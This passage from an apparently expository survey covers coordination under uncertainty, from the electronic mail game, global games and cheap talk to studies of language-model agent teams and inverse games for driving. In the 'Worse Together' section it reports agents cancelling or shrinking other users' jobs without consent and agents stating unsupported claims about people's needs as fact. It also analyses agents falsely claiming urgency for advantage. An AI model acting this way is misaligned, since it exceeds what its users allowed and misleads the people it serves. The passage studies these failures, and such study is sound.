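The same argument applies to any number of messages, so C and D never launch. A more reliable connection doesn't help. If the loss rate is ε, the chance that an agent's last message was the one that got lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than half. With a loss rate of 1%, both agents still wait, even though an average of 99 messages get through on a good day.

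Sensible people seem unlikely to keep waiting after fifty confirmations. Each extra message adds a step to the argument for waiting, and at each step one agent relies on the other having followed all the earlier ones. An agent that doubted that the other had done so might reasonably launch.

The result also depends on there being no fixed limit on the number of confirmations. If C sent one message and D never confirmed it, C's expected payoff from launching on a good day would be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and D would launch whenever the message arrived. In this game the agents do better without confirmations, because a missing confirmation gives C a reason to hesitate.

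Other changes make less difference. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that coordination still fails when the timing of messages is more realistic. It also fails with more than two players if they meet in public but never all at once.

### When nearly common knowledge is enough

Even after fifty confirmations, C and D are not very close to common knowledge by the measure that Monderer and Samet (1989) used in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has probability at least p, everyone thinks with probability at least p that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. With p equal to 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

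Common p-belief depends on how confident the agents are at the weakest level, not on how many levels they can list. C and D should launch only if each thinks the other will launch with probability at least 0.6, the point where the expected gain (0.6 × 2) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 3). Suppose they agreed to launch once a certain number of messages had been sent. Whatever the number, one agent's latest message would be the one that brought the total to it. That agent would think its message was more likely than not to have been lost, so it wouldn't trust the other to launch. The good day never becomes common p-belief for any p of 0.5 or more, even though each agent is certain of many levels of "C knows that D knows".

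Suppose a mediator sees whether the day is good and, if it is, sends each agent one message. Each message again has a 10% chance of getting lost. An agent that receives its message knows that the day is good and is 90% sure that the other agent knows too. When both messages arrive, it is common 0.9-belief that the day is good. Launching is then worth 1.5, as it was for C with a single message, so both can launch. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* also concludes that agents can coordinate through a mediator if message failures are rare enough. In this example, they can coordinate as long as the loss rate is below 40%.

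Monderer and Samet proved more generally that agents can come close to any equilibrium they could reach with common knowledge of the payoffs, provided that the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief with p near 1. Engineers can meet this condition much more easily than they can establish common knowledge. An unreliable broadcast to all agents can satisfy it in cases where a long private exchange can't.

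### How slight doubt selects an outcome

Uncertainty can also help agents coordinate by leaving them only one equilibrium. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains the idea with two players deciding whether to invest.

| | Other invests | Other stays out |
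|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | θ | θ − 1 |
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 |

The number θ measures how good the investment is. If both players know θ exactly, both invest when it is above 1 and both stay out when it is below 0. In between there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where both stay out, and the theory does not predict which will happen.

Now suppose that each player sees only their own estimate of θ, which has a small random error. All values of θ are equally likely beforehand. A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out. If a player's estimate is just above 0, the other's estimate is about as likely to be below 0 as above it, so the other will stay out at least about half the time. Investing would then lose about half a point on average, so this player stays out too. That gives players with slightly higher estimates a reason to stay out, and the same reasoning then applies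 to players with still higher estimates.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the first round of this reasoning rules out investing at any estimate below about 0.15. The second round raises this limit to 0.25, the third raises it to 0.31, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.5 but never past it. The same reasoning from the top, starting with players who are sure to invest because their estimates are above 1, lowers the upper limit to 0.5. The only strategy that remains is to invest if the estimate is above 0.5 and stay out if it is below. Making the errors smaller doesn't change this cutoff.

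The surviving equilibrium needn't be the better one. If θ is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both players are almost sure that they would gain 0.4 each by investing together, but both stay out. The risk-dominant equilibrium survives. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium in which both players take the action that does best against an opponent equally likely to invest or stay out. Investing against such an opponent is worth θ − 0.5, or −0.1 here. Carlsson and van Damme proved that vanishing errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games with two actions each.

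This lets agents skip the long chain of reasoning, assume the other side is equally likely to take either action, and choose the best reply. Morris and Shin show that a similar shortcut works for large groups, where each player treats every possible share of players investing as equally likely. They also use the theory to explain why markets react strongly when central bankers announce what everyone already knows. Each listener learns from a public statement what the others have heard.

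However, the shortcut suits games in which players want to make the same choice. In the two-slot example, suppose each agent assumes its opponent is equally likely to choose either slot. For an urgent job, going early is then worth 2 and going late 0.5. For a flexible job, going early is worth 1.5 and going late 1. Both agents would therefore always go early and clash.

### Whether language models plan this way

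All these methods assume that an agent forms probabilities and picks the best action given them. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that language models come close enough to this to count as Bayesian agents, at least in repeated games with stable opponents. Its proof requires that a model never assign zero probability to anything the other agent might do.

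*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested the two steps separately in the open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played simple two-action games against opponents with fixed habits, a small version of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player secretly doesn't know the word the others are hinting at.

The researchers measured the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training a simple statistical tool, called a probe, to predict the hidden fact from the model's internal activity just before it chose an action. The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers in four of the five comparisons. Asking a model what it expects from an opponent can therefore underestimate the information it has.

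The models were worst at identifying an opponent's requirements. When two possible opponents differed only in how often they chose each action, and the prompt gave both sets of odds, probes on the larger models picked the right one more than 75% of the time. Accuracy was below 65%, and sometimes near the 50% expected from guessing, when the opponents differed in their payoffs, as Harsanyi's types do. For this, the model had to work out how each type would play and then compare that with the play it had seen. It could do each step alone but often failed to combine them. The models' beliefs also drifted from correct updating as games went on.

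The models also used their beliefs poorly. In the two-action games, choosing the best reply to the belief the probe decoded would have raised the model's payoff in about 95% of games. On a scale from random play (0%) to perfect play (100%), Llama 3.1 70B scored only 34%. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

Part of the problem was that the model tended to choose whichever action was labeled A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably raise payoffs.

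Sobotka and colleagues told the models to reply with only an action, so the main results show how they play without first reasoning in writing. The models are also small by current standards. With GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between beliefs and actions almost disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

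## Telling each other what is required

Agents that don't know each other's requirements can announce them. Before choosing a slot, A and B could each say whether their job is urgent, then let the urgent job go first, with ties going to A. Unlike the shared screen that showed both jobs, an announcement can be false. If both agents tell the truth, though, their joint payoff averages 5.5, the same as with the screen, compared with 2.8 when they had no information about each other's jobs.

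### Why both agents call every job urgent

Suppose A reports honestly and B has a flexible job. B's payoff depends on what it says:

| B's report | If A's job is urgent | If A's job is flexible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flexible" (true) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "Urgent" (false) | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

If B tells the truth, it goes late every time, because A wins the ties. If B lies, it still goes late when A's job is urgent but goes first when A's job is flexible. So B does better by calling every job urgent.

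This lie alone doesn't lower the joint payoff. It only lets B win the ties between two flexible jobs, which moves a quarter of a point from A to B on average. The loss comes when A lies too. If B always says "urgent", an honest A with a flexible job has to go late and gets 2. By also saying "urgent", A turns the case into a tie, goes first and gets 3. (A would have gained by lying even if B had been honest.)

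Both agents now say "urgent" whatever their jobs are, and A always goes first. The joint payoff averages 5, half a point less than under honest reporting, because A's flexible job sometimes goes ahead of B's urgent one. A averages 3.5, and B's average falls from 2.25 under honest reporting to 1.5.

An average of 5 is still much better than 2.8, but the improvement comes entirely from the tie-break. The agents would do equally well if they skipped the reports and agreed that A always goes first. Tossing a coin to break ties would be fairer but wouldn't make them honest, because an agent with a flexible job and an honest partner would average 2.25 by telling the truth and 2.75 by lying. The agents need some other reason to be honest, such as payments that make a false claim of urgency too expensive.

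### How much an unverifiable message can convey

Economists call such messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) shows that cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which nobody learns anything from the messages. Listeners ignore every message, so speakers have no reason to make their messages informative, and listeners are therefore right to ignore them. This can happen even when both sides want the same thing.

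Cheap talk can inform listeners only if speakers with different information want different responses. In Sobel's counterexample, a job market, every worker wants the highest wage. If claiming to be skilled raised wages, every worker would do it, so employers learn nothing from such claims. A and B are in the same position under the urgent-first rule, because each wants the other to step aside whether or not its own job is urgent.

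Many real cases lie between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who wants the listener to respond to the truth, but always a little more strongly than the listener would like. It proves that in equilibrium the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

For example, suppose A has a job that takes between 0 and 100 minutes, with every length equally likely, and only A knows the length. B decides how much machine time to reserve for it. B wants to reserve exactly what the job needs, while A wants 10 minutes more as a safety margin. If B believed the exact figures A gave, A would always add 10 minutes to the true length, so B can't trust them.

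A can still credibly say "under 30 minutes" or "over 30 minutes". B then reserves the middle of the stated range, either 15 minutes or 65. If the job takes exactly 30 minutes, A wants 40, which is 25 minutes from both. A prefers 15 for a shorter job and 65 for a longer one, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

The same calculation for other safety margins shows that a larger margin leaves less detail. Each range has to be longer than the one before it by four times the margin, so fewer ranges fit into 100 minutes.

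| Extra minutes A wants | Most ranges A can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1 (no information) |

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) cites simulations by Condorelli and Furlan that show a similar pattern in software agents that learn by trial and error. The agents' messages tended to become less informative as the speaker's and listener's goals grew further apart. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, credulity, in which a listener knows the speaker's incentives but still trusts the message too much.

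The difficulty goes away if agents can prove what they require. Sobel describes a pianist who demonstrates skill by playing, which an unskilled player cannot fake. If A and B could show each other a signed order with a deadline, an agent with an urgent job would show it, and an agent that showed nothing would reveal that its job was flexible. This would bring them back to 5.5.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

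In these models, agents understand every message at once and act on it correctly, but language-model agents often do neither. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much talking helps when several people's agents share a resource. Its benchmark was a single coordinator that receives every user's request and acts for all of them. The paper compared this coordinator with teams in which each user had a separate agent, some able to send messages and some not.

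They tested up to five models in each of four environments. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Qwen3.8-max. The environments had 77 scenarios in total, and the researchers usually ran each scenario at least 20 times per arrangement.

- **Compute budget:** agents for 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens, the units of text that a language model produces.
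- **Code release:** four agents each try to get a software fix tested and accepted before a deadline, using one or two shared test machines.
- **Clinic:** 17 to 52 agents each handle one caller to a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient can be seen only if a routine appointment moves.
- **Group bookings:** assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people fill in a shared food order or travel booking, and one person has made a particular request.

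The coordinator did better in all four environments. For the first two, the scores below are percentages of the best possible value. For the clinic, the score is the share of urgent patients booked in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked. For group bookings, it is the share of runs in which the request was honoured.

| Environment | Opus 5 team that can talk | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team that can talk | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
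|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Code release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |
| Group bookings | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

Talking did help with the compute budget, where silent teams reached only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5). It closed about 40% of the gap between the silent team and the coordinator for Opus 5, and a third for Sonnet 5.

In one budget scenario, four researchers wanted 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million. One needed 40 test results for an executive review on Monday, while another said that Friday was fine. At first, each agent had only its own user's message. The jobs all started automatically, and unless an agent cut something, they would use up the budget and might never finish. Every agent could cancel any job.

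In larger teams, most agents left this to someone else. The share of agents that took any action during the run fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so avoiding takeovers seems to have lowered the group's score.

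The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of not knowing other agents' requests. The coordinator knows every request, but it also works for everyone, while each agent in a team works for one user and hasn't been told to maximise the group's total. Even an agent that knew its user's job mattered little might have defended it. The scores also depend on values that the researchers assigned to the jobs, but when they tried other values in the same order of priority, the number of scenarios that the coordinator won barely changed.

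### Missing facts and unused facts

The clinic comes closer to separating ignorance from other failures, because Paliskara and colleagues ran each medical problem in two versions. The patient either explains everything in a single call or gives the facts across two to five calls, which may reach different agents in a team.

In one of the split cases, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin phones to postpone next week's blood test. Later his daughter phones a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that he started an antibiotic last night. His chart requires a blood test on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. He therefore needs a test today, but neither call sounds urgent.

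| Model | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts in one call | Team, facts split | Coordinator, facts split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

Splitting the facts caused most of the gap between team and coordinator for the GPT models. The GPT-5.6-sol team was 4 points behind its coordinator when the facts were given together and 36 points behind when they were split. For Opus 5, the gap grew only from 12 points to 14, so most of it had some other cause.

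The records of individual patients support this. In the split version, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run for 80% of the urgent patients whom the Opus 5 teams failed. For 57%, the agent handling the patient had them all when it last acted, but it often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Missing information was also a problem for the Sonnet 5 teams, where a single agent held all the facts for only 47% of the patients they failed. But even when Sonnet 5 agents had the facts in one call, they often sent urgent patients away with advice or a place on a waiting list.

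Sending messages did not help on average. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, teams without messaging scored 81% and teams with it scored 69.5%. Agents without messaging could still share information through notes on a patient's record, which all agents could read and write. Unlike a message, which has to reach the right agent at the right time, a note stays on the record for the next agent who opens it.

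Timing was a large part of the problem in group bookings. In one scenario, four colleagues share a food order with a $92 limit. One of them has coeliac disease and has left a note asking the group not to buy certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two ordinary gluten-free sides will do. An order that follows his note costs $91.90, so a well-meaning upgrade would exceed the limit.

Across the scenarios, the agent that placed the final order had been sent the request in 94–99% of completed runs, but the request was in its context (the text the model can read) in only 47–67%. Messages arrived only between turns, so an agent working on the order could submit it before the message arrived. The sender couldn't tell whether the other agent had read the request, the same doubt that kept C and D waiting in the electronic mail game.

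When the request was in the agent's context, the final order honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% when it wasn't. This is a correlation, and runs in which messages arrived in time may have gone better for other reasons. Late messages are also only part of the explanation, since the final order still failed to honour the request 32–44% of the time when the agent had it in context.

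Some messages made matters worse. In 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, an agent stated an unsupported claim about a person's needs or wishes as fact. Unlike B with its flexible job, these agents had no obvious reason to lie. The percentages are based on a Claude model's labels, which the researchers didn't check against human labels.

### What helped, and where

No single remedy worked everywhere. For the compute budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. Every version of the lead, including one that could only give advice, raised the score at every team size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. When they told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

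However, the coordinator was at a disadvantage in this contest. Its instructions ended "Do your best for everyone", while the lead was warned against equal shares and told to do the most good per token. With the same advice, the coordinator might have kept its advantage.

In the code release, adding a lead with no guidance lowered scores. In the hardest scenario, with only one test machine, teams that could talk reached 65% (Opus 5) and 55% (Sonnet 5) of the best result without a lead, but only 38% and 44% with one. Telling every agent the release manager's order of importance helped. Opus 5 teams then reached 97% without any lead, while Sonnet 5 teams reached only 67%. Sonnet 5 teams reached 95% when the agent with the least important fix was also told to stand down, but this extra instruction lowered Opus 5's score to 83%. These versions had only four or five runs per scenario, so the exact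 figures are uncertain.

The clinic agents needed instructions about what to do with the facts they had. The best set told them to find urgent patients an appointment that day, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Across both versions of the clinic, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both of the higher rates exceed the coordinators' scores, but the coordinators didn't get these instructions. The researchers had also chosen clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80%, which may have inflated the coordinators' scores in the original comparison.

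For group bookings, the best simple remedy was a software check that refused an order until the agent placing it had read its messages. The researchers tested it by rerunning bookings that had failed:

| Change | Opus 5 reruns that honoured the request | Sonnet 5 reruns that honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Agent must read its messages first | 73.1% | 62.3% |

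Many failures disappeared when the researchers simply tried again, so the first row is the baseline. The check added 28 and 32 points over that baseline, while the lead made almost no difference.

Telling agents to be careful worked less well than forcing them to be. In new runs, house rules told the agents to consult everyone before ordering and not to change other people's items unless those people's assistants had agreed. The share of runs that honoured the request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators' results. Even with the rules, more than 90% of the edits that violated the request by changing another user's items were made before that user's agent had sent any message.

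### The price of keeping a calendar private

Even agents that want to help each other may have good reasons not to reveal everything. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with meeting scheduling. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots, and five meetings arrive one at a time, each involving three of the agents. Some slots are free, some are permanently blocked, and others hold errands that an agent can move for a penalty. The penalty is the same for every errand in half of the 90 tasks and varies in the rest.

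For each meeting, the agents first exchange messages. Each participant then changes its own calendar without seeing what the others do, and the meeting counts only if all three put it in the same slot. These games mixed seven language models. Depending on the model, agents scheduled 77–93% of their meetings when costs were equal and 77–84% when costs varied.

Simple programs with fixed message formats show the value of disclosure. Zou and colleagues measured leakage by summing, across slots, how far the other agents' beliefs moved from a 50–50 guess.

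| What the programs reveal | Meetings scheduled, equal costs | Meetings scheduled, varied costs | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of every slot, to the organiser only | 100% | 100% | 12.4 |
| A broad set of possible slots | 100% | 99% | About 24–25 |
| Only whether a proposed slot works | 62% | 63% | About 0.1 |
| A narrow set of possible slots | 46% | 49% | 0 |

The program in the first row sent full information to one place. It scheduled every meeting, which none of the language models did, and leaked about half as much information as the program in the second row, so who receives the information matters as well as how much there is. A fixed form that collects the right numbers can evidently do better than a conversation, at least when everyone fills it in honestly.

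When costs varied, GPT-5.4 Mini's calendars had by far the highest avoidable costs of the seven language models, at 1.49 per game compared with 0.24 to 0.59 for the others. It sent about as many messages as the other models, and proposed slots and reported its availability as often, but only 6.3% of its messages mentioned its own costs or constraints, compared with 29.2% of theirs. Without this information, the other agents couldn't tell which errands were worth protecting, and the burden of moving errands fell unevenly.

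The agents' instructions may have contributed to this, because they forbade agents to share their cost figures and let them describe difficulty only in general terms. GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed these rules more strictly than the other models did. When costs varied, Llama 4 Maverick leaked the least of the seven models, yet it had the lowest avoidable cost and the fairest division of the burden. However, it took part in fewer games than most of the others, and the cost figures exclude meetings that were never scheduled.

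None of the agents revealed the private reasons for their appointments, such as a visit to a clinic. A user might reasonably accept an agent that says "Tuesday would be hard to move" without saying why.

CalBench assumes that agents report their calendars truthfully. An assistant that served only its own user could claim that every errand was hard to move, and the others would then do the rescheduling. This is the same tactic as B's false claim of urgency, applied to more slots.

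### When nobody mentions the deciding fact

Privacy and self-interest can't explain the result of a test that Anthropic published in August 2026 alongside its experiment on conflicting instructions. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates or properties, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better. Psychologists call this setup a hidden profile.

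Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other models were right between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Most of these groups would have done better by choosing at random between the two options, because their discussions settled on the one the shared facts suggested.

To succeed, an agent has to realise that the others don't know what it knows, tell them, and keep pressing the point after a majority has formed. The others then have to believe it. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way, because nobody volunteers the unshared fact or the person who knows it gives up too soon.

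More trust would help in this test but could do harm in others. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes and made similar decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar from its contradictions, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. In the route-choosing version, Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85% as the lying increased, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents need some way to judge which sources to believe, such as a record of how often each has been right.

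Agents may keep trying to cooperate despite false reports about each other's choices. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models play a repeated stag hunt, in which the joint option pays best if enough players choose it (in some games, at least three of five). They secretly reversed some agents' choices in the public record and in the game. Groups succeeded in 97% of rounds when one agent's choices were reversed, but in only 12% when four agents' were. In the four-agent case, the original choices would still have been enough for success in 78% of rounds. Most of the drop came directly from the reversed choices, and much less from agents losing trust in one another.

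### Sending a plan instead of a description

Even when an agent describes its situation honestly, the agent receiving the description still has to work out what to do. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) skips this step by using messages that divide the work, stating what the sender will do and what it asks the receiver to do next.

One example uses two agents in the video game Minecraft. Agent A knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of them has the job of making it. A should hand over planks if the job is B's, or the finished table if the job is its own. Without a message from B, the two tasks look identical to A and are equally likely, so A can succeed at most half the time.

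In GenCoord, they settle the matter as follows:

1. A proposes to deliver planks and asks B to make the table and put it in the order chest.
2. B accepts, rejects, or makes a counteroffer. If A has the job of making the table, B asks A to make it first, and A revises its plan.
3. Software checks that the two parts fit together, for example that A will deliver what B needs and in the right quantity. Only then does the plan become a commitment.
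4. A owes the delivery. B owes the rest of the work only once the software has confirmed that B received the goods.

B's counteroffer contains only the consequence that matters to A, and B never has to explain how it knows whose job it is. The software also checks separately whether the agents kept their commitment and whether they completed the original task, since two agents can faithfully carry out a bad plan.

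This compact format mainly saved time. With a small trained model, agents using it succeeded as often as agents using free-form messages, but the median time to reach a commitment fell by 68%. Most of that gain came from brevity, since the same information in a longer structured format took almost as long as free-form text. With a larger DeepSeek model, both methods completed nearly all the tasks, but free-form conversation needed 2.8 times as much generated text. Planning several steps at once, instead of one at a time, raised success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 91.3% to 98.1%.

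These agents share a goal and work in pairs. If an agent were self-interested, the checks could still confirm that planks changed hands, but they couldn't make the agent propose a fair division or be honest about who is responsible for a task.

Proposals would still help A and B with part of their problem. Suppose A speaks first and says, "I'll go early, you go late." B can act on this without knowing anything about A's job. If B goes late, A does best by going early, so B can believe the proposal even though A loses nothing by sending the message. The two agents never clash, and their joint payoff averages 5, the same as when both called every job urgent, because A would make this proposal whichever job it had.

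## Inferring requirements from behaviour

An agent can also learn what others need by watching what they do. This requires no shared message format and works even with agents unwilling to disclose their requirements. But what the agent learns is useful only if the other's requirements persist after the action that revealed them. So suppose A and B now meet every day, and each has the same kind of job every time.

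### One update

On the first day, A and B play the Bayesian equilibrium worked out earlier, in which urgent jobs always go early and flexible jobs go early with probability 0.2. If A sees B go early, the probability that B's job is urgent rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83.

If A sees B go late, the probability drops to 0, because an urgent job never goes late in this equilibrium.

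How much this helps depends on how the first day ended. In 48% of cases the agents chose different slots and can keep them. The agent in the late slot must have a flexible job, so the agents can't have picked the order worth only 4. In 16% of cases both went late, so each knows that both jobs are flexible, but they still need a tie-break. In the other 36% both went early, and each thinks there is an 83% chance that the other's job is urgent.

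The next update is harder because the agents change their strategies as they learn. Suppose both went early on the first day and treat the second day as a new game with the updated probabilities. In the symmetric equilibrium of that game, flexible jobs always go late and urgent jobs go early with probability 0.96. A job that goes early on the second day must therefore be urgent, while one that goes late has a 17% chance of being urgent. Going late on the first day ruled out urgency, so an observer that kept using the first day's probabilities would wrongly rule it out on the second day too.

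### Inverse games

A knew B's strategy for each kind of job and only had to work out which job B had. Usually an observer doesn't know the strategies either, and behaviour alone can be hard to interpret. When a car slows down near a junction, its driver may be cautious or may be making room for someone else.

Solving a game means starting from the payoffs and computing the equilibrium. An inverse game starts from the behaviour and looks for payoffs that would make it an equilibrium. Engineers need this because a game-based planner can't run without everyone's costs, and other agents' costs are private, as Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*. A typical method works as follows:

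1. Guess the unknown payoffs, θ.
2. Solve the game with those payoffs.
3. Compare the solution with the observed behaviour, y.
4. Adjust θ and repeat until the match is as close as possible.

The usual way to judge the match is maximum likelihood, which returns the single θ with the highest p(y | θ), the probability of the observed behaviour given those payoffs. A Bayesian method also considers how common each θ was to begin with, and it returns a whole distribution:

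p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ).

Maximum likelihood can select a requirement that the other agent probably does not have. Suppose only 10% of jobs in the two-slot example are urgent. In the symmetric equilibrium, urgent jobs still always go early, and flexible jobs now go early 56% of the time. If B goes early, the maximum likelihood estimate is that its job is urgent, because urgent jobs are more likely than flexible ones to go early. But the probability that B's job is urgent is only 0.1/0.6, or about 17%.

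Many inverse games also assume that each agent follows one definite plan, and they treat any variation as measurement error. A flexible job that goes early one day in five doesn't fit that assumption. In *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025) instead treat observed actions as draws from a probability distribution. They trained their model on fewer than 100 demonstrations. In simulations, a robot using the learned model to cross the paths of four other agents chose actions about as good as it would have with the true model.

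### Keeping more than one explanation

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, built a Bayesian estimator that is fast enough to use while driving. They trained a neural network on 560 simulated encounters between two cars, without giving it the other car's goal. The network takes that car's last 15 positions and headings and generates possible goals. During training, a game solver computes how both cars would drive if a generated goal were right, and the network adjusts until these paths match the recorded ones. Training takes about 14 hours, after which the network can generate 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds without solving any games.

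The researchers tested it in 1,500 simulated encounters at an intersection, where the other car was equally likely to go straight or to turn left into the test car's way. These are the collision rates when it turned left:

| How the test car planned | Other car reached the intersection first | Test car reached it first |
|---|---|---|
| On the full distribution of goals | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| On the likeliest goal in that distribution | 0.78% | 2.24% |
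| On a maximum-likelihood estimate | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| On a random guess from the learned prior, without watching | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Fitting a maximum-likelihood estimate to the other car's motion was hardly better than not watching the car at all. Before a car starts to turn, its motion fits going straight and turning left equally well, so the estimate is more or less arbitrary. In one example the estimate was "straight", and by the time the turn became obvious, it was too late for the test car to stop.

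Most of the improvement came from estimating the goal better, since even the car that planned for only the likeliest goal rarely collided. The percentages in the first column are consistent with a group of 129 runs, which would make 0.78% a single collision. Using the full distribution mattered more when the test car arrived first. In those runs, cars that had settled on one goal sometimes entered at the same time as the other car, and both had to brake. Using the full distribution also made the test car slightly overcautious in some of the runs where the other car went straight.

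Jain and colleagues counted a run as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the test car knew the other car's goal. By that definition, a fully informed car never collides. The test also used the same mix of goals as the training data, so the learned prior was correct. The results don't show how well the estimator would work where left turns are more common than in the training data.

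### When both agents are learning

The other car in those simulations always knew the test car's goal. Inverse game methods often assume this kind of knowledge, but the assumption is false when both agents are still learning about each other, and it then distorts what they infer.

Suppose A and B use the urgent-first rule, with ties going to A. A's job is flexible and B's is urgent, but B wrongly believes that A's job is urgent too. B therefore expects a tie and goes late. A assumes that B knows A's job is flexible, reasons that an urgent B would have gone early, and concludes that B's job is flexible. If A had known what B believed, it would have realised that B would go late with either job, and it would not have inferred anything about B's job from that choice.

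Soltanian and Zhang designed an algorithm called N-PACE to remove this bias. In their driving tests, each car has one hidden number, the weight it puts on keeping a safe distance, and a low number means an aggressive car. Each car keeps two estimates, one of the other car's number and one of what the other car believes about its own. It then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the game using its own true number and its estimate of the other's, and act on the solution.
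2. Solve the game again using both estimates, to predict what the other car will do given what that car believes. The same solution shows how the other car expects this one to behave.
3. Observe both cars' actions and compare them with the two predictions.
4. Correct both estimates. The simplest rule is

new estimate = old estimate − α × (predicted action − actual action) × (change in the prediction per unit change in the estimate),

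where α sets how fast the car learns. The tests use a Bayesian version of this rule.

In step 2, the mistaken method predicts the other car's actions using this car's true number, as if the other car already knew it, whereas N-PACE uses the other car's current estimate of that number. Because both cars start with the same estimates, see the same actions and apply the same corrections, they always hold the same pair of estimates.

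In one test, two simulated agents steered a single lander. One controlled the lander's angle and knew only the target's horizontal position, while the other controlled its thrust and knew only the target's vertical position. When each agent assumed that the other knew the whole target, their estimates overshot and the lander came down in the wrong place. With N-PACE, it landed close to the target.

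In another test, a moderately aggressive car had to merge in front of or behind a very aggressive one. When each car knew how aggressive the other was, the merging car gave way. When each assumed throughout that the other was cautious, they collided. When they began with that assumption but used N-PACE, the merging car gave way slightly later than with full knowledge. Soltanian and Zhang chose this case to show the danger, and they note that the mistaken assumption doesn't always cause a crash.

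The intersection test gives a better idea of how often it does. Two cars crossed each other's paths 300 times, with randomly drawn levels of aggressiveness.

| What the cars knew or did | Collisions in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| Each knew the other's number | 0 |
| Each assumed that the other knew its number | 12 |
| N-PACE | 4 |
| N-PACE with weak signalling (η = 0.1) | 1 |
| N-PACE with medium signalling (η = 1) | 0 |
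| N-PACE with strong signalling (η = 10) | 0 |

N-PACE still had four collisions because learning takes time and the cars had only five seconds. Signalling speeds it up. Each car's cost gets an extra term,

η(θ̂ − θ)²,

where θ is its true number, θ̂ is what the other car believes that number to be, and η is the weight on being understood. A car can then lower its cost by driving in a way that corrects the other's belief, even if this isn't the most efficient way to cross. The difference between four collisions and none could be luck in a sample of this size. However, signalling also made the cars' estimates more accurate, and stronger signalling helped more.

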